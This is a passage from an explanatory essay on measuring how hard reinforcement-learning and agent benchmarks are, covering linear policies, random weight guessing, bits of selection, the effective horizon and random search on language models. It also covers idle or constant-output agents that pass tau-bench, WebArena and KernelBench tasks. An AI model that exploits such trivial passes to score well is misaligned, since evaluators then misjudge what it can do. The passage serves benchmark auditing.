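Some of the unsuccessful runs would have reached a high score with more episodes, while others got stuck on a policy that small changes could not improve. The slower humanoid runs produced odd gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl. Scores on Half-Cheetah depended least on the random seed. Researchers often use that task to test seed sensitivity, so their methods may look more reliable than they would on other tasks.

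### Where linear policies fall behind

Half-Cheetah is also the task in which ARS lost most clearly. After 10 million time steps it averaged 5,024 points, compared with about 8,000 for soft Q-learning, a deep learning method, and about 11,500 for SAC. The task has no alive bonus, so SAC's higher score means that its robot ran roughly twice as fast as ARS's. The best average ARS reached with any setting was 6,722. SAC also led in Ant, by about 2,500 to 2,072, while ARS was ahead in Hopper and Walker2d.

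In the later comparison by Raffin and colleagues, which stopped after one million steps, ARS beat SAC only in Swimmer. One million steps is very little for ARS in Walker2d, where it took 8 million on average to reach a score of 3,830 in the 2018 experiments. Linear policies therefore need more data than modern deep learning on most of these tasks. They may come closer when data is unlimited, since a few linear policies for Walker2d eventually scored over 11,000, but in Half-Cheetah no linear policy in these comparisons came near SAC.

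### Why does such a simple method work?

Strong evidence suggests that the tasks need only simple controllers. Two quite different algorithms, the natural policy gradient and ARS, both found linear policies that walk, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of either one. It holds for the standard tasks at the scores in question, but the redesigned walker task, which included getting up from the ground, already favoured richer policies. The gap in Half-Cheetah could mean that no linear policy can run that fast, or that the search failed to find one.

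These policies also bear on claim (c), that the policy itself searches for good actions. A linear policy has no memory, makes no predictions and compares no alternatives, so it cannot be a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. Since such a policy can score 11,600 on the humanoid task, a high score there is not by itself evidence that a network searches internally.

Another possible explanation is that good policies are easy to find. If a small random change often improves the return, a search can make progress without any information about the robot. Salimans and colleagues argue that more weights don't necessarily make a search harder. For example, feeding every input to a linear model twice doubles the number of weights, but with a smaller step size and less noise, the search proceeds exactly as before.

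Basic ARS passed the thresholds in five of the six tasks, failing only on the humanoid, but in Hopper it needed 45 times as many episodes as full ARS. Even with full ARS, most Walker2d runs failed. The search also needed a training reward without the alive bonus. Rajeswaran and colleagues first tried a plain gradient method and found it very sensitive to the step size. A search that starts from a matrix of zeros seems able to find good policies, but only with suitable settings.

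Recht adds that the simulator makes the tasks easier than real walking. When a leg touches the ground, the force on it changes suddenly, and these changes are a large part of what makes walking hard to control. MuJoCo smooths them out to run fast. He concludes that the benchmarks are easy and that a gait that works in the simulator, even the best humanoid's, may not work in reality.

This explanation has the least direct evidence. Recht judged the gaits by eye, and he and his colleagues did not test the policies on a real robot or in a more accurate simulator. An odd gait may also be physically possible. People can hop on one leg, and the reward depends only on speed, balance, effort and contact forces. In Raffin and colleagues' test on a real robot, the policy that lost almost all its speed was a neural network. If a simulator allows unrealistic movement, both complicated and linear policies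 can exploit it.

### Tuning, and the meaning of "random"

The NIPS reviewers disagreed about what the paper had shown. One called the results startling and thought they raised serious questions about how researchers evaluate their algorithms. Another remained unconvinced after reading the authors' reply, and thought the experiments would have proved the tasks too easy only if plain random policies had scored close to reinforcement learning. This reviewer objected that ARS used different versions and settings for different tasks, since algorithms customized for a problem usually do well on it, while the strength of more complex methods is that they are general.

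The objection applies more to the episode counts than to the policies. A linear policy with 33 parameters can make the hopper hop, so the task doesn't need a neural network, however much tuning it took to find those parameters. But the figure of 1,973 episodes excludes the episodes used to choose the hyperparameters, so it is a poor guide to how long the search would take on a new robot.

Mania and colleagues make the same criticism of the whole field. They imagine an algorithm that minimizes a simple function from random samples. A researcher fixes the seed and tries many step sizes until one lands almost exactly on the minimum after a single step. By the usual count, the algorithm needed one sample, even though tuning used many and the same step size would fail on another function. Mania and colleagues give their own ranking step as an example, because it adds a setting to tune and made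 an already efficient method look even more efficient.

The word "random" can also mislead. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) distinguish sequential random search, which Salimans et al. and Mania et al. used, from parallel guessing, in which no guess depends on the result of another. They cite *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* as one of the few studies of this kind of guessing. ARS samples its search directions at random but uses the returns to update M, which makes it iterative learning. Its results therefore support claim (a), that training raised the return, but don't show that a policy with random weights would do well.

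### Random search on language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried random search on language models with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) changed all the weights of a model at once, using only 30 random variants per round. Earlier work with evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more variants for much smaller networks. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, a correct answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

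They compared the method with PPO and with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. For GRPO, it shows the result from the better of two settings for each model.

| Model (billions of weights) | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
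| Qwen-2.5 (1.5) | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7) | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (1) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3) | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8) | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies did best with every model, using the same hyperparameters throughout. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but tried only a small grid of values, so better tuning might narrow the gap. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies directly with GRPO and reports similar accuracy for the two.

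Gan and Isola dropped the repeated updates. Their method, RandOpt, adds random noise to a model's weights thousands of times, tests every variant on a small set of problems, and keeps the best ones, which then vote on the answer to each new problem. With up to 5,000 variants and 50 voters, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies given the same amount of training computation. The models had 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, and the tasks included mathematics, programming and chemistry.

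The vote explains part of this success. A single RandOpt variant did much worse than 50 voting together, and in the main comparison PPO and GRPO answered each question only once. When the other methods also got 50 votes, they improved to about 79% on Countdown with one 7-billion-weight model.

Blind guessing works here because pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, has already given the model most of the skills it needs. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, an early model with 0.1 billion weights, and large gains began only at about 1.5 billion weights.

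The effect also appeared in a small network that continues curves. Without pretraining, random changes to the weights hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, such as lines, sine waves and square waves, the changes produced many different continuations, and some fitted a test line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement. Guessing thus worked when the network had learned several behaviours and a small change to its weights was enough to produce the right one.

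Random search's chance of success varies by model and behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found improved variants for 12 of 18 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Random search succeeded more often for behaviours that a wide range of weight changes could bring out. For the three behaviours with the narrowest ranges, it found no successful variants of any model.

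A successful random search therefore means something different for a language model than for the hopper. The hopper's search started from zero and found 33 numbers, so the result shows that the policy can be simple. A language model improved by random changes still has billions of weights. Its score shows that the last stage of training was easy, but doesn't show how complicated the policy is or whether it searches internally.

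The gains may not require better reasoning. Gan and Isola found that one improved model newly got credit for 31.3% of the problems in GSM8K. This total consists of 19.0% where the original model had found the right number but written it in a format that the scoring program rejected, and 12.3% where its answer had been wrong. A large part of GRPO's improvement also came from the answer format.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested variants without changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. They created each variant by adding a random number to each token's score and keeping those numbers the same for all problems, so one variant might slightly prefer "so" and another "thus". They then selected the best variants and took a vote among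 them, as in RandOpt.

The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model in per cent. Ordinary voting takes 50 random answers from the unchanged model and chooses the most common one.

| Task | Unchanged model | Random weights | Random token preferences | Ordinary voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
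| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Searching random token preferences did about as well as searching random weights, although it tried only 1,000 variants instead of 5,000. On Countdown, ordinary voting produced the whole gain. Dufour and colleagues conclude that selection, voting and variety among the answers are enough to explain the improvement, though they don't rule out that useful variants also exist near the original weights. Selection matters more for weaker models, where it removes variants that are often wrong.

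The USPTO result also shows why such scores need a trivial baseline. The task is to name the type of a chemical reaction, and some types are much more common than others. The random token preferences raised accuracy partly by making the model give the most common answer more often. When every type counted equally, the token preferences scored 26.7% and the random weights 29.7%. With a weaker model, both random weights and ordinary voting scored below a program that always gives the most common answer.

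## How can a task's difficulty be measured without training a policy?

Augmented Random Search learns from its episodes, so the number of episodes it needs to solve a task depends on its settings as well as on the task. Drawing policies at random and counting how many succeed involves no learning. If many succeed, the task is easy regardless of the training method.

### Guessing the weights of recurrent networks

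The idea comes from research on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry some of their internal signals forward. In the 1990s, researchers struggled to train these networks to remember something for hundreds of steps, because the error signal used in training fades as it passes back through the sequence. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, reported that random guessing solved several of the field's test problems faster than the new methods that researchers had used those problems to promote. They tested their own network, LSTM, on a harder problem.

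Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, described the method in detail. They drew every weight of a network at random between −100 and 100 and checked whether the network correctly classified 100 training sequences of 500 to 600 elements each. If it made a mistake, they drew new weights. The networks that passed also correctly classified at least 99% of new sequences.

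| Task | Guesses needed on average | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Latch: remember one number despite noise | 6 | 1,600 trials |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even or odd? | 2,906 | about 3,400 trials, with 12% errors |
| Parity with noisy inputs | 41,400 | similar to the above |
| Two-sequence: recognize the first three elements | 68,000 | 2,900 trials |
| Tomita grammar 1 | 182 | 23,000 to 46,000 sequences |
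| Tomita grammar 2 | 1,511 | 77,000 to 200,000 sequences |
| Tomita grammar 4 | 13,833 | 46,000 to 210,000 sequences |

The Tomita grammars are simple rules about strings built from two symbols. The first, for example, accepts only strings made entirely of 1s. Six guesses is far fewer than 1,600 trials, although the comparison with earlier results is rough, because checking one guess can take up to 100 sequences and most of the earlier experiments used shorter sequences.

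The latch task has only three free parameters, and getting their signs right is almost enough to solve it. There are only eight combinations of signs, so a guess often works. In the two-sequence task and in parity with noise, the exact values of the weights matter more, and guessing was much slower than the best learning method. Schmidhuber and colleagues recommended guessing as a first check on any new benchmark, but not as a way to train networks, because realistic tasks need too many weights or too much precision.

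### Ten thousand random networks

Those tasks involved classifying sequences, with no environment to act in. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu applied the same idea to five small reinforcement-learning tasks from OpenAI Gym:

- CartPole. A cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced, and earns one point per step for up to 200 steps.
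- MountainCar. A car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. It loses one point per step until it reaches the top, for up to 200 steps.
- MountainCarContinuous. The car can choose how hard to push. It gets 100 points at the top and pays for the force it uses.
- Acrobot. Two linked rods hang from a pivot, and the agent swings the free end up to a certain height. It loses one point per step.
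- Pendulum. The agent swings a rod upright and holds it there, and loses points whenever the rod is tilted or moving.

They used three network designs: one linear, one with a hidden layer of four units, and one with two such layers. For each design and task, they generated 10,000 networks, drawing their weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They ran each network for 20 episodes and averaged its scores. The whole study took less than 20 hours on one 32-core computer.

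The table shows the best average that any of the 10,000 networks achieved. The "solved" scores come from public leaderboards.

| Task | Solved score | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −137.7 | −123.3 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 96.1 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −77.3 | −76.0 |
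| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −870.4 | −635.3 |

CartPole was trivial. More than 3% of the linear networks, which have only eight weights, averaged over 195 points without training. At the other extreme, the best guessed weights in Pendulum scored far below the solved threshold.

Oller and colleagues write that simple or even linear networks can solve CartPole, MountainCar and MountainCarContinuous. Their table doesn't support this for MountainCar, where the best of these networks fell 10 points short of the solved score. That network still got the car up the hill in about 120 steps on average, so the claim holds if "solved" just means reaching the top.

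They preferred the whole distribution of scores to a single measure of difficulty. When the networks are sorted from worst to best, their average scores rise smoothly in most of the tasks, so a method that improves a policy in small steps should be able to make progress. In MountainCar, a large share of the networks never reach the top, and these all score −200. A learner that starts among them gets the same score for slightly better and slightly worse policies, so it needs some way to explore more widely.

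### From guesses to bits

If a random network succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N networks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

and the average number of guesses up to the first success is 1/p. For CartPole, p is about 0.03, so one needs about 33 guesses on average. A hundred guesses succeed with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Such probabilities quickly become very small, and a logarithm makes them easier to compare. If a random policy succeeds with probability p, the task takes −log₂ p bits of selection, which is the number of times you have to halve the set of random policies to leave only the successful fraction. A success rate of one half corresponds to 1 bit, and one in 1,024 to 10 bits. CartPole needs −log₂ 0.03 ≈ 5 bits.

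In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a general measure of optimization based on the probability that a random selection would produce an outcome ranked at least as high by preference as the actual one. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. If the actual outcome is the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, the probability is 2/8 and the optimization power is 2 bits. For a benchmark, the outcomes are average scores, and the random selection is a draw of network weights.

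The same calculation works for other kinds of trivial policy. Choosing one of the Atari console's 18 joystick actions takes at most log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits, which is enough to find the policy that crosses the road 21 times in Freeway. The latch task takes about 2.6 bits, and parity without noise takes about 11.5 bits.

In MountainCarContinuous, at least one network with two hidden layers passed 90 points, but fewer than ten did, because 99.9% scored 73.5 or less. The success rate in the sample was therefore between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to a difficulty of 10 to 13 bits.

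No network succeeded in Pendulum, so the result gives only a lower limit on its difficulty. If the true success rate were 0.0003, a sample of 10,000 networks would still contain no success about 5% of the time. Pendulum therefore probably needs at least 11.7 bits with any of these designs, and may need far more.

### What the number of bits depends on

A task has no single number of bits, because the result depends on how one draws the policies and on what counts as success.

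A task's measured difficulty can depend heavily on the network's design. In the parity task, Schmidhuber and colleagues needed 2,797 guesses (about 11.4 bits) with one design, but only 250 (about 8 bits) after they removed the connections from each hidden unit to itself. Oller and colleagues found that networks usually did better without bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its signals. With two hidden layers, the best score in MountainCarContinuous was 96.1 without bias terms and 74.2 with them.

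The range of the weights also matters. The variance is a likely reason the linear networks scored zero in MountainCarContinuous, although Oller and colleagues got nearly the same results from normal and uniform distributions and saw no need to adjust it. To climb the hill, the car has to push in the direction it is already moving, which a linear policy could do by multiplying the car's velocity by a large weight. The velocity never exceeds 0.07 in the simulator's units, so a weight of 50 would give an output of tanh(50 × 0.07) ≈ 0.998 at top speed, or almost full force. A weight of 1 would give only 0.07. Draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 are almost never above 4, so the sample contained no such policy.

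In ordinary MountainCar, the car takes the action with the highest output, however small the outputs are. The linear networks produced the best score of all in this version. The zero in the continuous version is therefore probably weak evidence about what linear policies can do.

The measured difficulty also depends on the score threshold. In MountainCar, about 1 in 1,000 linear networks scored −144 or better, which corresponds to a difficulty of 10 bits. None reached −110, so the difficulty at that threshold is more than 11.7 bits.

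Readers have raised similar objections to Yudkowsky's proposal. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that compares several such measures, points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The number of bits then depends mostly on where a person is, and finding the right probabilities for "no optimization" is most of the problem. Another reader replied that the measure was meant to depend on prior beliefs, since it measures how surprising an outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. With random networks, the probabilities are explicit and anyone can repeat the draw, but somebody still has to choose them.

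### Policy information capacity

The success rate also doesn't measure how consistent each policy is. Suppose half of all policies always score 1 and the other half always score 0. A learner can tell good policies from bad ones after one episode each. Now suppose every policy scores 1 in half of its episodes by luck. The overall success rate is the same, but there is nothing to learn in the second case because no policy is better than another.

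Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, proposed a measure that separates these cases:

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ = θ)].

R is the return of an episode, and Θ is the randomly drawn weights. H is the entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, which measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is the entropy of the returns of all policies together. The second is the entropy of a single policy's returns, averaged over the policies. The difference measures how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the return. It is 1 − 0 = 1 bit in the first example and 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the second.

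They estimate it much as Oller and colleagues estimate success rates. They draw many sets of weights, run each for many episodes, sort the returns into narrow ranges and calculate the entropies from how often returns fall in each range.

A second version, policy-optimal information capacity, gives more weight to high returns. It labels each episode "optimal" with probability

exp((r − r_max) / η),

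where r_max is the highest possible return and η determines how quickly the probability falls below it. With r_max = 200 and η = 50, an episode that scores 150 counts as optimal 37% of the time. The measure is the information that the choice of policy gives about this label. To avoid an arbitrary choice, Furuta and colleagues use the η that makes the result largest.

They tested both measures on 12 tasks, including the humanoid, Half-Cheetah and the five classic control tasks. To compare the measures with how well training works on each task, they averaged the scores of many training methods and settings, then rescaled the average so that 0 was the worst random policy's score and 1 was the best score that any method or random policy achieved.

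The second version had a correlation of 0.81 with these training scores. The variance of the random policies' returns, which is close to what Oller and colleagues examined, had a correlation of only 0.37. The original version correlated mainly with how well random policies did, at 0.40. These figures are uncertain because there were only 12 tasks. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.94 for the 0.81 correlation.

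Across these 12 tasks, the average score of random policies had a correlation of 0.14 with the average score of trained policies. A high average score for random policies on one of these tasks therefore does not necessarily mean that trained policies will also score well on it.

Both measures can give the same value to a very easy task and a very hard one. The capacity is 0.19 bits if 3% of random policies always succeed and the rest always fail, and it is the same if 97% always succeed and the rest always fail. In the valley where the ball rolls to the bottom by itself, every policy gets nearly the same return, so the capacity is close to zero, as it would be in a task that no random policy could solve. The scores themselves are needed to tell these cases apart.

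The main experiment also required 56 million episodes per task, because Furuta and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights for each of 56 network designs and ran each set for 1,000 episodes. Augmented Random Search needed about 143,000 episodes to make the humanoid walk. A rougher estimate would need far fewer than 56 million, but measuring difficulty this way doesn't necessarily take fewer episodes than training.

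They suggest using the measures to choose between reward functions before training. They found that the measures correlated positively with training results for 16 reward functions on each of two tasks. They add that the measures indicate only how easy a reward is to maximize, so the designer still has to check that it rewards the right thing. A reward function that gives a humanoid most of its points for standing could score well.

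### Acting on the value of random play

Random policies can also be useful to a learner even when none of them succeeds. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that in many benchmark tasks, the best action can be identified from the average results of random play.

They assembled 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen games and 33 on small grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state that could occur in each task, tens of millions in some cases, so they could calculate the best policy exactly.

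The value of an action under random play is the average return from taking that action now and acting at random afterward. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest value at every step. The table shows when the greedy policy works, using the returns for two versions of a task with two steps and two actions.

| First action | Second action | Return in version A | Return in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
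| Left | Left | 4 | 2 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |

In version A, going left first is worth (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 under random play and going right is worth 1. The greedy policy goes left, then left again, and gets 4, the best possible return. In version B, left is worth 2 and right is worth (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5. The greedy policy goes left and gets 2, although going right and then left would give 3. Random play undervalues going right first because half the time it then goes right again, which returns 0.

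The greedy policy is optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, about two thirds, as it is in version A. PPO, a deep learning method, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy. It has two settings: k, the number of actions it tries out systematically, and m, the number of random episodes for each trial. It works as follows:

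1. Start at the first step. For every possible sequence of k actions, play m episodes that begin with that sequence and continue at random.
2. Average the returns for each sequence, and find the sequence with the highest average.
3. Keep the first action of that sequence for good.
4. Move on to the next step. Every new episode first replays the actions kept so far, then tries out sequences of k actions as before. Continue until the end of the episode.

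With k = 1, GORP is the greedy policy with estimated values. With k = 2, it would solve version B, because it would try "right, left" as a pair and get the return of 3.

If there are A actions and an episode lasts T steps, GORP repeats the procedure T times, tries Aᵏ sequences each time, and plays m episodes of T steps for each sequence. That makes T²·Aᵏ·m steps in total. Since m can be written as a power of A, the total equals T²·Aᴴ with

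H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that lets GORP find an optimal policy at least half the time. For example, suppose a task has 3 actions and 50 steps, and GORP succeeds with k = 1 and m = 81. Then H = 1 + log₃ 81 = 5, and GORP needs 50² × 3⁵ ≈ 608,000 steps. In the worst case, a learner would have to try about half of all 3⁵⁰ action sequences, or about 10²⁵ steps.

The first 50 steps of Freeway are a real example with these dimensions, and their effective horizon is at most 10.2. A chicken that moves at random after the first step rarely gets across, but it is slightly more likely to if its first move is up, and enough random episodes reveal the difference.

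The effective horizon is long when random play gives almost no information. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the first correct action has a higher value than the others, but random play almost never completes the rest of the sequence. GORP then needs so many episodes that the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is short, even when the agent receives all its points at the end.

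### How well does it predict training?

GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than the deep learning method DQN in more than half of the 155 tasks. In seven full-length Atari games, also run without randomness, it beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the effective horizon to calculate a theoretical prediction of how many steps each task would take, and compared it with the number PPO and DQN needed on the tasks those algorithms solved. The rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The step counts of PPO and DQN correlated with each other at 0.77, so the effective horizon predicts each algorithm's step count about as well as the other algorithm's step count does.

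With the best cutoff, the effective horizon correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all in 86% of tasks, and it was equally accurate for DQN. PPO solved 95 tasks and DQN 117, so always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. The effective horizon's improvement over that baseline is considerable for PPO and more modest for DQN.

Potential-based reward shaping can also change the effective horizon without changing the ranking of policies. It can spread a single distant reward over many steps, which makes random play more informative. In 77 reshaped versions of the grid worlds, the predicted change in training time correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

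Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete list of a task's states, which is rarely available. One can run GORP instead, but if GORP succeeds, it has also solved the task. The effective horizon is therefore more useful for explaining why training works than as a substitute for training.

### When the environment is unpredictable

GORP produces a fixed list of actions, so it has the same weakness as the Brute. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added sticky actions, with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, to all 155 tasks. GORP then reached the optimal return in only 26 of them.

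Random play was still informative, however, since the greedy policy achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the tasks with sticky actions. The difficulty was estimating the values, because an agent may never see exactly the same state twice and so can't simply average over repeated visits.

Their new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from the current state and action. For k above 1, it improves the predictions in k − 1 further rounds, each of which assumes that the agent will choose the best action at the following step. The definition of the effective horizon also changes. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it becomes

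H = k + log_A(1 / Δ²),

where Δ is the smallest difference between the value of the best action and that of the next best in any state. The smaller this difference, the more episodes it takes to detect. With 3 actions, k = 1 and a difference of 1/9, H is again 1 + 4 = 5.

PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks with sticky actions, DQN solved 76 and SQIRL solved 69. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned k and m separately for each task, which helped SQIRL. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep learning methods rather than a replacement for them. Its results show that many of these tasks need very little exploration beyond random play.

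### What does the difficulty show about the policy?

A high guessing rate shows that a task requires little selection. Five bits of selection are enough for CartPole, so a good score there is very weak evidence that a training method works well and gives no reason to think that the trained policy plans ahead. A network might still plan ahead, since a complicated policy can also balance a pole.

Even this conclusion applies only to the distribution the policies are drawn from. If a network has search built into it, as TreeQN does, random weights might do well because of that design. Similarly, Gan and Isola's random changes to language models started from pretrained weights. In both cases, the number of bits leaves out the earlier work of designing or pretraining the network.

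A low guessing rate doesn't show that the successful policy optimizes. A random code opens a six-digit lock with a probability of one in a million, so finding the right code takes about 20 bits of selection, four times as many as CartPole. But a policy that enters the right code just carries out a fixed list of six actions. The task in which only one sequence earns a reward has the longest possible effective horizon, and an open-loop policy also solves it.

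The linear policies for walking robots are a less artificial example, since nobody would expect to find a running humanoid among 10,000 random matrices.

Yudkowsky writes that a highly optimized event is strong evidence for the optimization process that produced it. But that process can be outside the policy, as it was with the walking robots. The number of bits is the same whether the selection happens during training or inside the policy while it acts.

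The effective horizon can cause a similar confusion because it counts steps of lookahead, which GORP's learning algorithm does during training but the finished policy does not. A short effective horizon means training can succeed with little lookahead. When it is long, random exploration will probably fail, but a good policy found by another method may be as simple as the code for the lock.

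## Can an agent that does nothing pass a benchmark for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as database commands or a web browser. On some benchmarks for these agents, doing nothing passes a large share of the tasks because those tasks start in the correct final state. In Atari Tennis, by contrast, doing nothing scored well because it avoided losing points.

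### Scoring the final state

τ-bench simulates customer service. As Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, explain, one language model plays the customer, while the agent looks up and changes records in a company's database and has to follow the company's written policy. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with a goal state that an annotator has specified. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), there are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

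Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent passes if the final database matches the goal database. If the ticket is refundable, the goal database contains a cancellation and a refund, so the agent has to make both changes. If the ticket is non-refundable, the agent should refuse, and the goal database is the same as the starting one. An agent that never answers the customer also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

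Other benchmarks score agents in a similar way. *EgoUseBench* (2026), in which agents fill shopping carts and do other tasks on websites, uses the rule

success = 1 if N(x_T) = N(g) for some g in G, and 0 otherwise.

Here x_T is the final state of the website, G is the set of acceptable goals, and N removes differences that don't matter, such as the order in which items appear. The rule lets agents reach the goal in different ways and correct their mistakes before the end, but it can't show why the website is in the right state.

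Some benchmarks check for unintended changes as well as task completion. AppWorld, where agents write programs to operate nine apps, tests for both, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). The tests for unintended changes catch careless agents, but an agent that does nothing passes them.

A refusal task resembles Flint's bottle cap. The database starts in the goal state and stays there, so the outcome doesn't show that anything moved it towards the goal.

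### The idle airline agent

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested one agent on τ-bench that returns immediately without doing anything and another that outputs the entire database, whatever the customer wants.

| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the idle agent did.

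The second agent passes a few more tasks because some require the agent to tell the customer something, and the scoring program only checks whether the required text appears somewhere in the agent's replies. If the required text is "4", a reply that contains the whole database will almost certainly include it.

Requiring an agent to pass repeated trials favours the idle agent even more. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent passes a task in all of k trials, averaged over the tasks. If an agent passes a task half the time, its chance of passing it eight times in a row is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. GPT-4o's pass^8 was below 25% on the retail tasks. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for any k.

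The idle agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, while GPT-4o's score of 35% is equivalent to passing 17.5 on average. GPT-4o must therefore have failed some of the tasks that inaction passes, most likely by changing the database when the policy forbade it. We can infer little from its score about the other 31 tasks, because it could have passed anywhere from none of them to an average of 17.5, or 56%.

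A later audit, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), tested τ-bench's official scorer by feeding it recorded conversations without running a language model. A successful conversation scored 1. It scored 0 after the auditors corrupted one of its database changes, and a conversation with a wrong required answer also scored 0. An empty conversation passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%). Zhu and colleagues report 6.0%, which corresponds to 7 tasks, and the audit does not explain the difference. These results suggest that the scorer compares databases correctly and that the problem lies in tasks that require no database change and no answer.

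### Other trivial passes and a checklist

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of popular kinds of website, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A" because the website doesn't contain the information. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that grades these answers marks an empty reply as correct. An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the tasks this way.

In KernelBench, agents must write fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark tests these programs on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues point out that some of the functions the programs must compute give the same output for all of these inputs. One example is relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the result is always zero. Another is the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so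 their mean is always 1/n. A program that ignored its input and returned the right constant would pass such a test, much as an open-loop policy can succeed without observations.

Zhu and colleagues turned these and other problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

- Task validity. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
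- Outcome validity. A positive result should mean that the agent really completed the task. For example, the correct answer should be too complicated to guess, listing every possible answer should not work, and trivial changes to the environment should not produce the goal state.
- Reporting. Developers should describe known flaws and estimate their effects, give confidence intervals, and report results for humans and for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

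They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only GAIA met the requirement to report results for a trivial agent, but it used a search engine, which is much more useful than an idle agent.

This omission is easy and cheap to fix because an idle agent needs no language model. For BIRD, where agents translate questions into database queries, the example report by Zhu and colleagues gives a do-nothing score of 0%. An idle agent cannot succeed there because an empty query does not return the requested data.

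### What changed in τ²-bench

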